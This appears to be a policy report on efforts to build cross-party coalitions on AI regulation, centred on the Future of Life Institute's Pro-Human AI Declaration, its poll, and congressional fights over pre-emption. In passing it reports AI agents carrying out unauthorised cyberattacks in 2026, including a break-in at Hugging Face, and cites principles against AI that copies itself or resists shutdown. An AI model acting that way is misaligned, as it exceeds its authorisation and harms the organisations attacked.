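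The essay was written to calm the dispute, and it withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers can't tell how common the worst insults were. But it identifies a disagreement that better manners wouldn't remove. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Someone who puts the chance near zero will naturally see research on it as a waste of money.

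Later events have partly supported the safety camp on this question, because the cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are merely "spicy autocorrect". But an unauthorised attack is still far from human extinction, and an ethicist could reasonably blame the companies that released the agents.

### Attempts to mend the split

People from both camps met informally at academic conferences in 2023, and Stanford University held a workshop on subjects that interested both. In October that year the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter on three American policies meant to deal with present harms as well as future ones. One of them, licensing, is in the letter's title. The two groups cooperated on something more specific than the Asilomar principles, though two organisations can agree much more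 easily than a whole field can.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* suggests that small concessions would help. Some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, even if the danger is real. Such talk makes the companies' products sound powerful, which can attract staff and investors and give the companies more influence over regulation. Safety researchers could grant this without changing their beliefs about the risk. Other critics reject bridging the divide because they think it lends respectability to a view that doesn't deserve it.

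The essay also describes safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people why they dismissed rogue AI. Such questions may be normal among safety researchers, but the ethicists felt interrogated and trusted them less afterwards. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023), by outside researchers who studied the AI safety community, raises the concern that people who mostly talk to one another may stop noticing their shared assumptions. It traces the community's fears to effective altruism and its interest in the distant future.

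### The Curve

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, deliberately brings together people who disagree about AI. The first, in 2024, had 220 participants, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). They included safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The 2025 conference had about 350 participants, including AI researchers, critics of the industry, labour leaders and conservative policy analysts. The institute chooses whom to invite and favours small groups and private conversations over lectures, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*.

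Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) collects participants' comments on that year's meeting. Jack Clark of Anthropic noticed that safety researchers from the San Francisco area and people on the hard right had similar fears about what AI might do to society, and thought they might form a coalition. Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found people on the left and right equally troubled by how much AI assistants will know about their users. Sabrina Ross of Meta noted that pessimists and optimists both want companies to be open about their models, pessimists so that people can catch dangers early and optimists because openness builds trust and helps AI to spread.

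These comments are useful examples of what opponents might agree on, but they are poor evidence of how often opponents agree, because the organisers asked only a few participants for their views and chose what to publish. Participants who thought the three days were wasted would also have had little reason to send in a comment. Ross and Clark work for companies that benefit from looking open to criticism.

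Some of the discussions produced results that outsiders can check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society gradually, took part in a three-hour session with people who expect very rapid progress. The next month, he and writers from both sides published a list of points they agreed on, including the value of transparency and auditing.

Another idea at the 2025 conference made less progress. Anton Leicht, the commentator who has warned safety advocates against joining a broad movement, describes it in a guest essay for Second Thoughts. It was a deal in which safety advocates would get federal rules for the most capable models and accelerationists would get federal pre-emption of many of the state laws they dislike. Leicht met few people at the conference who would have rejected the deal if it had been available. But many had fought each other over SB 1047, and each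 side suspected the other would cheat or hold out for better terms.

The fear that party politics will split The Curve is also mainly Leicht's, though the organisers thought it worth publishing. He warned that safety advocates might drift into a general campaign for regulation, critics of present harms into a backlash against technology, and market enthusiasts into naive accelerationism, though he thought they could still avoid this. A year later Congress still hadn't agreed on pre-emption. The split he feared may have blocked a deal, but so may ordinary disagreement over what the law should say. The deadlock suggests that a deal popular among 350 guests in Berkeley can be very different from one that Congress will pass.

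The October 2026 conference was more guarded. Zvi, in *The Curve Bends You*, reports that the Chatham House Rule now applied by default because AI had become serious business in both Washington and San Francisco. He found people frightened but more hopeful than the year before, because AI companies and politicians had begun to respond to the danger. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a warm atmosphere with underlying dread. Both men had been invited back, so neither is a detached observer, but they mention things that the organisers' advertising leaves out.

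### Designing a meeting of experts

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) offer the most detailed advice on running such meetings. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, with unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts in mind. They drew on the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and on handbooks for mediators of violent conflicts. They admit that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues and that their advice may not fit other meetings. Cross-party meetings differ from American-Chinese talks in that Republicans and Democrats share a language and a Congress but compete for the same voters.

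The guide recommends the Chatham House Rule so that people can speak freely and won't reject a good proposal because of who made it. Its advice on hiding the guest list is less definite, because secrecy protects participants from attack but makes the meeting less credible. The main organiser of the 1975 meeting believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. Organisers can compromise by naming some participants and publishing a summary afterwards. If a meeting is meant to influence party supporters, organisers eventually have to release some names, because a pastor, for example, can't reassure a congregation that doesn't know the pastor took part.

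According to the guide, facilitators should ask open questions, restate what people have said before answering it, and point out when two people are talking past each other. If the whole group gets stuck, they can split it into smaller ones. Facilitators should also be open about why they took the job. Funding also affects whether people trust a meeting. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. A conservative might similarly distrust a meeting paid for entirely by a donor to AI safety groups, so organisers would do well to find a second funder whom conservatives trust.

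Guest and colleagues also suggest spending much of the time on technical questions, where right answers are easier to recognise. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly argues for letting scientists lead. It cites a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed "red lines" for AI, but warns that scientists have political biases too and that politicians can use their findings selectively. The quarrel between ethics and safety researchers is another reason for caution, because technical training didn't help them agree about which risks were real.

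The beach at San Juan was useful too, since participants in the Pugwash conferences found that meals and outings helped them trust one another. The experiment with video calls between Democrats and Republicans also produced warmth, but it didn't last, so organisers probably have to bring the same people together again. But if they invite only the same people each time, fewer new people get to meet, and the guide leaves that choice to the organisers.

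It also advises organisers to make clear how little some participants can promise. Suppose a policy adviser at an AI company tells a union leader over dinner that she supports compulsory safety tests, and six months later her company lobbies against them. The union leader may conclude that the adviser lied, when her superiors overruled her. Organisers could prevent some of these misunderstandings by asking all participants at the start which decisions they can make alone and who must approve the rest. If hardly anyone can commit an organisation to anything, the organisers should either aim for a list of ideas to take home or invite more senior people.

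## The New Orleans meeting and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute first sought agreement about AI among researchers and executives, and later turned to leaders of membership groups and congregations and to people with public audiences. In January 2026 it brought about 90 guests from the left, the right and several religions to a hotel in New Orleans, and in March it published the result as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The gathering is the clearest example so far of an AI meeting meant to cross party lines.

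### From one demand to 33 principles

In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex all signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson and five Nobel laureates.

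It was unusual for Bannon and Rice to sign the same political demand, but signing required little of them. They didn't have to meet, and their signatures didn't commit any union or church to the demand. A ban on superintelligence also gives a union or a parents' group little to campaign on if its members mostly worry about layoffs or chatbots. The declaration brought in such organisations by adding their concerns to the institute's own.

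The organisers tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the technology site The Verge. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, invited Joe Allen to both meetings. Allen had been a correspondent for Bannon's show and later joined Humans First, the "America First" group that campaigns on AI. Almost nothing else about the Manhattan meeting is public.

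Much of the work took place away from New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union had talked to Tegmark for months. She helped draft the declaration but couldn't attend the meeting. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), several drafting workshops took place before the coalition gathered in New Orleans to ratify the text.

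The New Orleans meeting almost certainly took place from 26 to 28 January. The organisers give those dates in the PDF of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and on a website they made for the meeting. Nguyen dates it to early January.

### How the organisers ran the meeting

Guests arrived without knowing who else would be there. The organisers don't seem to have explained this choice in public, but it made it harder for anyone to pressure guests to stay away because of who else was coming. If a union official had heard a week earlier that she would be sitting next to someone from Bannon's show, her colleagues might have pressed her to stay at home. Conservatives could have faced the same pressure over the progressive guests. The drawback is that guests couldn't ask their organisations beforehand whether they objected to the other attendees.

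The meeting used the Chatham House Rule, so a pastor could openly agree with a socialist there without being named in the press. But outsiders have to rely on the few participants who chose to talk about the meeting, and these may be the most enthusiastic ones.

Company leaders had helped choose the Asilomar principles in 2017, but this time the institute invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, told Nguyen that this was deliberate. At other events she had seen companies' interests dominate because the companies were so large and rich. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, added that former colleagues now ran companies racing one another, and that the American government, which could have restrained them, was backing them instead.

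Leaving the companies out probably made agreement easier, but it also made the agreement less informative. Nobody at the meeting had a strong interest in pointing out a principle's drawbacks or whether engineers could comply with it. Cass Sunstein's warning about groups that hear mostly one side's arguments applies here, even though the guests disagreed about almost everything except AI.

The meeting opened with the institute's view of the problem. Richardson reports in *Keep the Future Human*, an account for the G20 Interfaith Forum, that Aguirre told the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. Most polls have found much lower support, at least for stricter rules, and citing this figure suggested to everyone from the start that they were expected to agree. Aguirre also said the industry was in a "race to replace" people, a phrase the institute uses in the declaration's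 preamble.

Participants then discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, how it would affect human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. These questions closely match three of the declaration's five headings. Some ideas would have appealed to unions, such as having workers' organisations act as a counterweight to the companies. Participants also raised concerns closer to those of churches, such as despair among young men and chatbots that imitate intimacy, and heard that many religious communities felt unprepared for AI.

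Allen told Nguyen that the political tensions remained, but he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. They opposed legal personhood for AI, companies that profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and lethal weapons controlled by AI alone. He compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. He admitted that people had begun to see particular AI models as partisan, with Musk's Grok as "based" and Anthropic's model as "woke", but he thought the labels meant nothing.

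The organisers asked the participants to approve the principles, and even the least popular won 94%, which in a group of 90 leaves about five people who didn't approve. The result can't be due to the institute's staff alone. About a dozen of them are on the meeting's website, and if they all voted in favour, approval among everyone else was still about 93%.

The choice of guests matters more. The biographies on the website cover about 100 people, six of them from a firm that helped to run the event. By a rough count, 20 guests worked for organisations concerned mainly with AI safety. Progressive and labour groups had more than twice as many people there as openly conservative media and political organisations. Religious groups are harder to assign to a side, and some people on the website may not have attended. Still, this was a meeting of AI's critics, more from the left than the right,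 so 94% approval among them is a poor guide to what Republicans in general would accept.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The website for the meeting also has a draft of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is almost identical to the text published on 4 March. The only real difference is that the draft lists the principle "Capability Honesty" under both human control and corporate accountability, while the published version lists it only under human control. This principle requires companies to describe accurately what their systems can and can't do.

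The duplicate probably explains why news reports disagree about the number of principles. The draft has 34 entries and the final text has 33, the number Hardin gives. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, gives 34, perhaps because its writer counted from a version that still had the duplicate.

It is harder to know how much the participants influenced the text. Richardson writes that the organisers asked them to identify principles and wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting, which suggests that they helped draft it. Hardin's press release describes a gathering to ratify a text that already existed. Both accounts may be true if the organisers revised the draft during the meeting and then posted the new version on the website. But if the website shows the text as it was when guests arrived, the only change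 after three days of discussion was one deletion.

Allen's account suggests that the declaration left out some of what the participants agreed on. He said they agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, yet the principles mention only weapons of mass destruction. In the week before publication, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over whether the armed forces could use its AI in lethal weapons without human oversight. A principle on human control of lethal weapons might have made the declaration look like support for one side.

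The final text was ready five weeks before the launch. Ekō, a progressive campaign group that runs a petition for the declaration, dates the PDF to 28 January. The institute therefore spent those weeks gathering support and commissioning a poll, which can't have influenced the wording.

### Whose concerns the principles serve

The Future of Life Institute groups the principles under five headings covering human control, concentrated power, relationships and childhood, personal freedom, and corporate accountability. The table instead sorts each principle by the camp whose main concern it seems to address. Several would fit in more than one row.

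| Concern | Who cares most | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI safety advocates | 7 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe; an off switch; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Children, family and what it means to be human | Parents' groups, religious and family conservatives | 7 | No exploiting of children's emotional attachment; tests of chatbots for suicide risk; no legal personhood for AI |
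| Wealth and corporate power | Unions, progressives, populists in both parties | 6 | No monopolies; no bailouts; shared prosperity; democratic support for changes to work |
| Freedom and privacy | Civil libertarians on the left and right | 3 | Free speech and religion; power over personal data |
| Honesty and liability | Consumer groups, AI ethics advocates, families who have suffered harm | 10 | Labels on AI-made content; legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

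Loss of control, the institute's own concern, accounts for about a fifth of the principles. The section on superintelligence closely follows the October 2025 statement, with one small change. The statement required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will" be developed safely, but the declaration requires them to agree only that it "can" be. The later wording is slightly easier to satisfy, because scientists may think safe development is possible without expecting it to happen.

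Some of the principles are specific. One would require independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems, unless it is obvious that people can control them. That goes much further than testing a finished model before release. Another would make executives criminally liable for banned products aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. Chief executives could not sign these as casually as the leaders of AI companies signed the Asilomar principles.

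Other principles leave difficult questions unanswered. One is that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly", which a progressive might read as a call for higher taxes on AI companies and a conservative as a call for more factory jobs. The ban on superintelligence would end only with "strong public buy-in", but the declaration doesn't specify whether that means a referendum, a vote in Congress or a favorable opinion poll.

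In their principles, the signatories also avoid any mention of data centres, the environment, racial or other discrimination, or competition with China. Some of these are among the AI issues that most divide Republicans and Democrats, and discrimination is central to the work of many AI ethics researchers. The signatories don't name pre-emption either. One principle opposes exempting AI companies from oversight, but a signatory could read that as opposing all pre-emption or only pre-emption by a federal law that sets no rules of its own.

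### What a signature means

According to the published PDF, signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Only the institute signed the preamble, which contains the harshest language, including a charge that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The PDF links to a Sam Altman essay about people merging with machines, presumably as an example.

Without the word "spirit", such a long text would have been very hard to sign. If each of the 33 principles had 94% approval and people objected to each one independently, only 13% (0.94 to the power of 33) would have accepted all of them. The real share must have been much higher, because 94% was the lowest approval for any principle and the same people probably objected to several. But it could still have been well below 94%.

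So nobody can tell from Bannon's signature whether he supports sharing AI's profits, or from the actors' union's signature whether it wants a ban on superintelligence. Two organisations attached reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, published a separate statement supporting the "spirit" of the principles and adding eight demands, such as collective bargaining and copyright protection. It also objected to the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable. The Verge at first named the whole federation as a signatory, based on information from the institute, and later corrected this.

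By 23 November 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisation count overstates the breadth of support, because the published list contains duplicates and many tiny businesses. A few of the other organisations matter much more than the total. The American Federation of Teachers can reach members in nearly every congressional district, the Institute for Family Studies has influence with religious conservatives, and the Congress of Christian Leaders is headed by Johnnie Moore, a former evangelical adviser to Trump. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed, but as an individual.

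Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, later signed the declaration even though companies had been excluded from the meeting. He also co-founded DeepMind, whose founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Suleyman already held similar views before signing. Shehadi (2025), in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, reports that he wanted limits to keep the technology under human control.

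### The poll

The Future of Life Institute, working with the firm Tavern Research, polled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. Some questions asked voters which of two opposing statements they preferred, and others asked whether they agreed with a single principle (*New Poll*, 2026).

The main pair described two general approaches to AI. In the first, AI works for people, who keep control of it and don't lose their place to it. Society also stops a few from gaining too much power, looks after children and personal relationships, guards privacy and makes companies pay for the damage they cause. In the second, AI progresses quickly without heavy rules, safety comes mostly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. The table shows the results for this pair and four narrower ones.

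| Subject | Preferred the institute's position | Preferred the opposing statement |
|---|---|---|
| General approach to AI | 80% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Companies' responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% |
| Monopolies and shared benefits | 69% | 16% |

On the general approach, 89% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the institute's position. The margin of error was 4.7 points for the whole sample and probably six or seven for each group, so the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The institute understated the gap when it described Harris voters as only "slightly" more supportive.

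The main pair of statements is unbalanced. The first lists half a dozen benefits and mentions no drawbacks, while the second is mostly about what the government wouldn't do. The second doesn't promise new medicines, higher wages or a lead over China, which are the reasons people usually give for moving fast. When Politico's September 2026 poll asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, Trump voters were nearly evenly split. Much had happened in the seven months between the polls, and the questions differed, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the 73% would disappear once voters had to give something up.

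The narrower pairs of statements are somewhat better. The opposing statement on children, for example, allowed AI to act as a tutor, coach or companion if users wanted that, which many parents might find useful. The institute also gave less weight to people who did badly on attention-check questions, some of which were about politicians who don't exist. This was a sensible precaution, because some people answer online polls carelessly.

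Reports of the poll give different figures for its most popular result. Nguyen gives 80% for the most popular and 69% for the least popular, and both match the results of the paired questions. Hardin gives 83% for the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI, and says a principle about exploiting children was second, at 77%. But in the institute's own report, 85% agreed that people should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems, and at least three other results were above 77%. So Hardin's ranking is wrong, and the source of his 83% is unclear. These discrepancies don't affect the overall finding, since every figure is above two thirds.

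Sixty-nine percent agreed with banning superintelligence until scientists consider it safe and the public strongly supports it, while 9% disagreed. More than a fifth took neither side, which is unsurprising for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so opponents of a ban would have many people left to persuade.

Javorsky told Nguyen that the poll was a way to check whether the people at the meeting were representative. She was right to look for such a check, but an organisation that had chosen the principles and worded the questions was poorly suited to provide it. Better evidence comes from other pollsters who found similar support for specific safeguards, especially the University of Maryland's programme, which showed people the opposing arguments before asking for their views. But the programme didn't test support for a ban on superintelligence, the declaration's most ambitious demand, so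 its results support the principles on oversight much more strongly than the ban.

### The adverts

The institute also planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", which first ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute announced the campaign on 9 February, but the press release of 4 March dates its launch to "earlier this month", and AFP repeated this.

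According to AFP, the institute said it chose these five states because people there were already feeling AI's economic effects. All five were due to elect a senator in November 2026. As a charity, the institute can't endorse or campaign for candidates, but it can make voters care about an issue that candidates then have to address. The budget was a fifth of the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action. Adverts can repeat the declaration's message to people who will never read its 33 principles, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether these adverts changed anyone's mind.

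### Did the meeting bring opponents together?

Many of the declaration's well-known signers already agreed with the institute. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Branson had all signed the October statement, three months before the New Orleans meeting, and Allen had spent years warning Bannon's audience about AI. Their signatures show that AI has critics on both sides of the partisan divide, but aren't evidence that the meeting persuaded anyone.

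The organisations that signed are a better argument for the meeting. A union, a conservative family institute and a group of Christian leaders had now endorsed the same document, and they could be embarrassed if they later abandoned it. Another notable signatory is Meredith Whittaker, who now heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She scoffed in 2023 at the AI executives who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but in 2026 she signed a much longer text that includes a ban on superintelligence. Leaving out the companies and adding principles on corporate power may have made her willing to sign, although she never had to endorse each principle separately.

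The organisers could have invited a few sceptics of regulation, such as a libertarian economist or a small AI start-up, without letting large companies dominate. In their defence, they were founding a coalition, and nobody expects a union to invite the employer to its first meeting. Weingarten reasoned similarly, telling Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but would make them much more nervous with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives beside it. Building a coalition is a good reason to hold such a meeting, but it means the organisers can't also present the result as what Americans in general would conclude.

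The institute hosted the meeting, wrote the preamble, commissioned the poll, paid for the adverts and published the signatures. The process would have been easier to trust if a conservative organisation had shared some of this work. Depending on one organiser is also risky for the coalition, because opponents only have to discredit the institute. Opponents were already attacking the wider movement. David Sacks had made his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" by November 2025, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). AFP reported in its coverage of the declaration that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China.

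"Doomerism" is a misleading description of the declaration. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in it, most of the principles concern people's present lives, and the preamble describes a future of "unprecedented health and prosperity". The institute can also cite some evidence of Republican trust. On 9 March, five days after the launch, it announced that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

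The complaint about innovation and China is harder to answer. The declaration does not cover what would happen if the United States banned superintelligence and China did not. Its supporters could reply that China also has reason to fear a system nobody can control, or that the ban should be part of a treaty. But the signatories would have to make these arguments themselves, and they might not agree on them. For example, a union might accept a treaty that Bannon would call a surrender of sovereignty. Coalition members had another chance to discuss such questions at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026.

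### How partners present the declaration

Once a coalition publishes a text, its members present it to their own followers in their own way. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Hardin's press release, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. By contrast, Ekō attacks billionaires such as Musk and Altman in its petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and argues that AI should enrich humanity because it was built on everyone's knowledge. On another page, *Pro Human Declaration*, it adds that AI "belongs to all of us", accuses tech billionaires of infiltrating the government and asks for a million signatures.

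This is how an incompletely theorised agreement should work, but it can also give followers a party cue the organisers didn't intend. A Trump supporter who first sees the declaration on Ekō's site will probably take it for a left-wing petition. The risk is somewhat smaller than on most subjects, because Bannon attacks Musk too.

Humans First, which signed the declaration, drew criticism from both directions when it held a public meeting in a New York church. Its director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, had co-founded Women for Trump. Half an hour into the event, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" online, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Spitfire News complained that the organisers stressed their nonpartisanship to the Manhattan audience while the group's social media was full of its MAGA members. It added that they only briefly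 mentioned their support for a Florida bill that would require parents' permission for children to use companion chatbots. Some opponents of the bill dislike age checks and digital IDs.

Partisans on each side can therefore always find someone in the coalition to object to. The coalition can still succeed, because a senator who wants to vote for a bill needs only a few allies whom the senator's voters trust. But many of the prominent Republicans who signed were broadcasters and campaigners rather than officeholders. Jeff Denham, a former Republican congressman from California, signed eight years after he lost his House seat, when he no longer risked losing a primary.

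## What the coalitions achieved in Congress, at the White House and in the 2026 elections

Opponents from both parties won their biggest victory on AI six months before the New Orleans meeting, when they defeated a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. House Republicans had passed the ban in May 2025 as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

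### Who stopped the ban on state laws

The ban's opponents had different reasons. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Seventeen Republican governors defended states' right to make their own laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about children and about musicians, whose voices a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Steve Bannon used his show to campaign against the ban because he thought it would free big technology companies from any control. AI safety advocates feared a decade with no binding rules.

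The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Two days before the vote, Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and on people's voices and likenesses. Child-safety groups and Bannon attacked the deal, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day. By then the ban had no chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voted to keep it. Some of the 52 Republicans who voted against the ban would probably have accepted the shorter version.

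The opponents also needed only four Republicans to join all 47 Democrats, because the ban was in a budget bill and a simple majority could remove it. Blackburn changed her mind straight after her allies protested, which makes this the best evidence that pressure from both sides has changed a federal decision on AI. However, the opponents did not have to agree on a new rule, and no cross-party meeting had brought them together, so the vote supports coalition-building more than it supports such meetings.

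### What pre-emption's supporters tried next

In the autumn of 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December when members of both parties objected. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws a few days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that only Congress can do what the president and the commission are attempting.

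States still came under pressure to weaken their AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's broad 2024 AI law in court. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

In Utah, the White House opposed a fellow Republican's AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google, proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a state House committee with no votes against. In February 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it went no further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

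That result should interest any Republican in Congress who fears a primary over AI. Fiefia defied a Republican White House on AI and Republican voters still promoted him, whereas Bob Inglis lost his seat after departing from his party on climate change. But one state primary can't show that defying the party is generally safe, and voters may have had other reasons to prefer Fiefia.

The industry has a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, told a panel in December that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He thinks such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, which may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group also claims that pre-empting state laws would save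 the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in the House, a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze because they expected companies to use it in court against other state laws.

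### The Pro-Human Assembly

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a few days later. According to Nicastro, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported the idea.

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington to promote the declaration it had published in March. The speakers included Coxon, Bernie Sanders and Bannon. Two Republican members of Congress, Blackburn and Chip Roy, also spoke, as did the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

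Sanders and Bannon both attacked the AI companies as "oligarchs", but disagreed about nearly everything the government should do. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. Bannon told the same audience that the answer was "not legislation", and wanted to press Trump to take executive action, Scripps News reported. He also suspected companies that asked for safety rules of trying to form a cartel, an argument similar to one some investors make against regulation.

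Sanders and Bannon were even further apart on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A government would have to choose between these plans, because China would be unlikely to sign a treaty with a country trying to keep it out of the field altogether.

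In 2025, Sanders and Bannon had agreed on a practical step, opposing the ban on state AI laws, but at the Assembly they agreed only that someone should restrain the companies. A Republican senator who watched them could conclude that worrying about AI was respectable, but would have learned little about which bill to support.

Some speakers had their own aims. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, said parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good one on children's online safety. Weingarten hoped Democratic politicians would promise to give safety the same importance as innovation, and that this would help swing the election (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). She can campaign for Democrats and still work with Republicans on AI, but her hope gives Republicans a reason to be wary of the coalition.

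### How the parties' leaders reacted

Trump posted his "hoax" remarks the day before the Assembly. He also called people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, warned about China and wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leaders, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, called for urgent action.

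Advocates had hoped to prevent opposing party cues like these. The cues were still less clear than those on climate change, because J.D. Vance took a different line from Trump the next day and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was helping to negotiate a safety bill. But Hindustan Times reported that a partisan divide remained despite the mixed line-up at the Assembly.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and seemed to be using "superintelligence" as a better name for AI in general. The remark therefore probably wasn't a considered answer to Sanders.

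A week later, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip-maker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, though the Associated Press reported that it left open the possibility of later regulation.

Trump signed the accord 15 days after calling AI risk a hoax. That reversal could be evidence that public pressure works on him, but the public was not the only source of pressure. Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk had all supported a slower pace, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The accord also fell well short of what either Sanders or Bannon wanted, and it matched what Johnson had proposed all along. Trump may have signed it to avoid a law as much as to satisfy people who wanted one.

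### What became of the bills

On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators to introduce a cross-party bill as early as the following week. The negotiators wanted the bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought the chance of action before the elections was "essentially" gone. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that on the day of the accord the two main negotiators, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, confirmed that talks were at a standstill, and quoted Cruz as frustrated.

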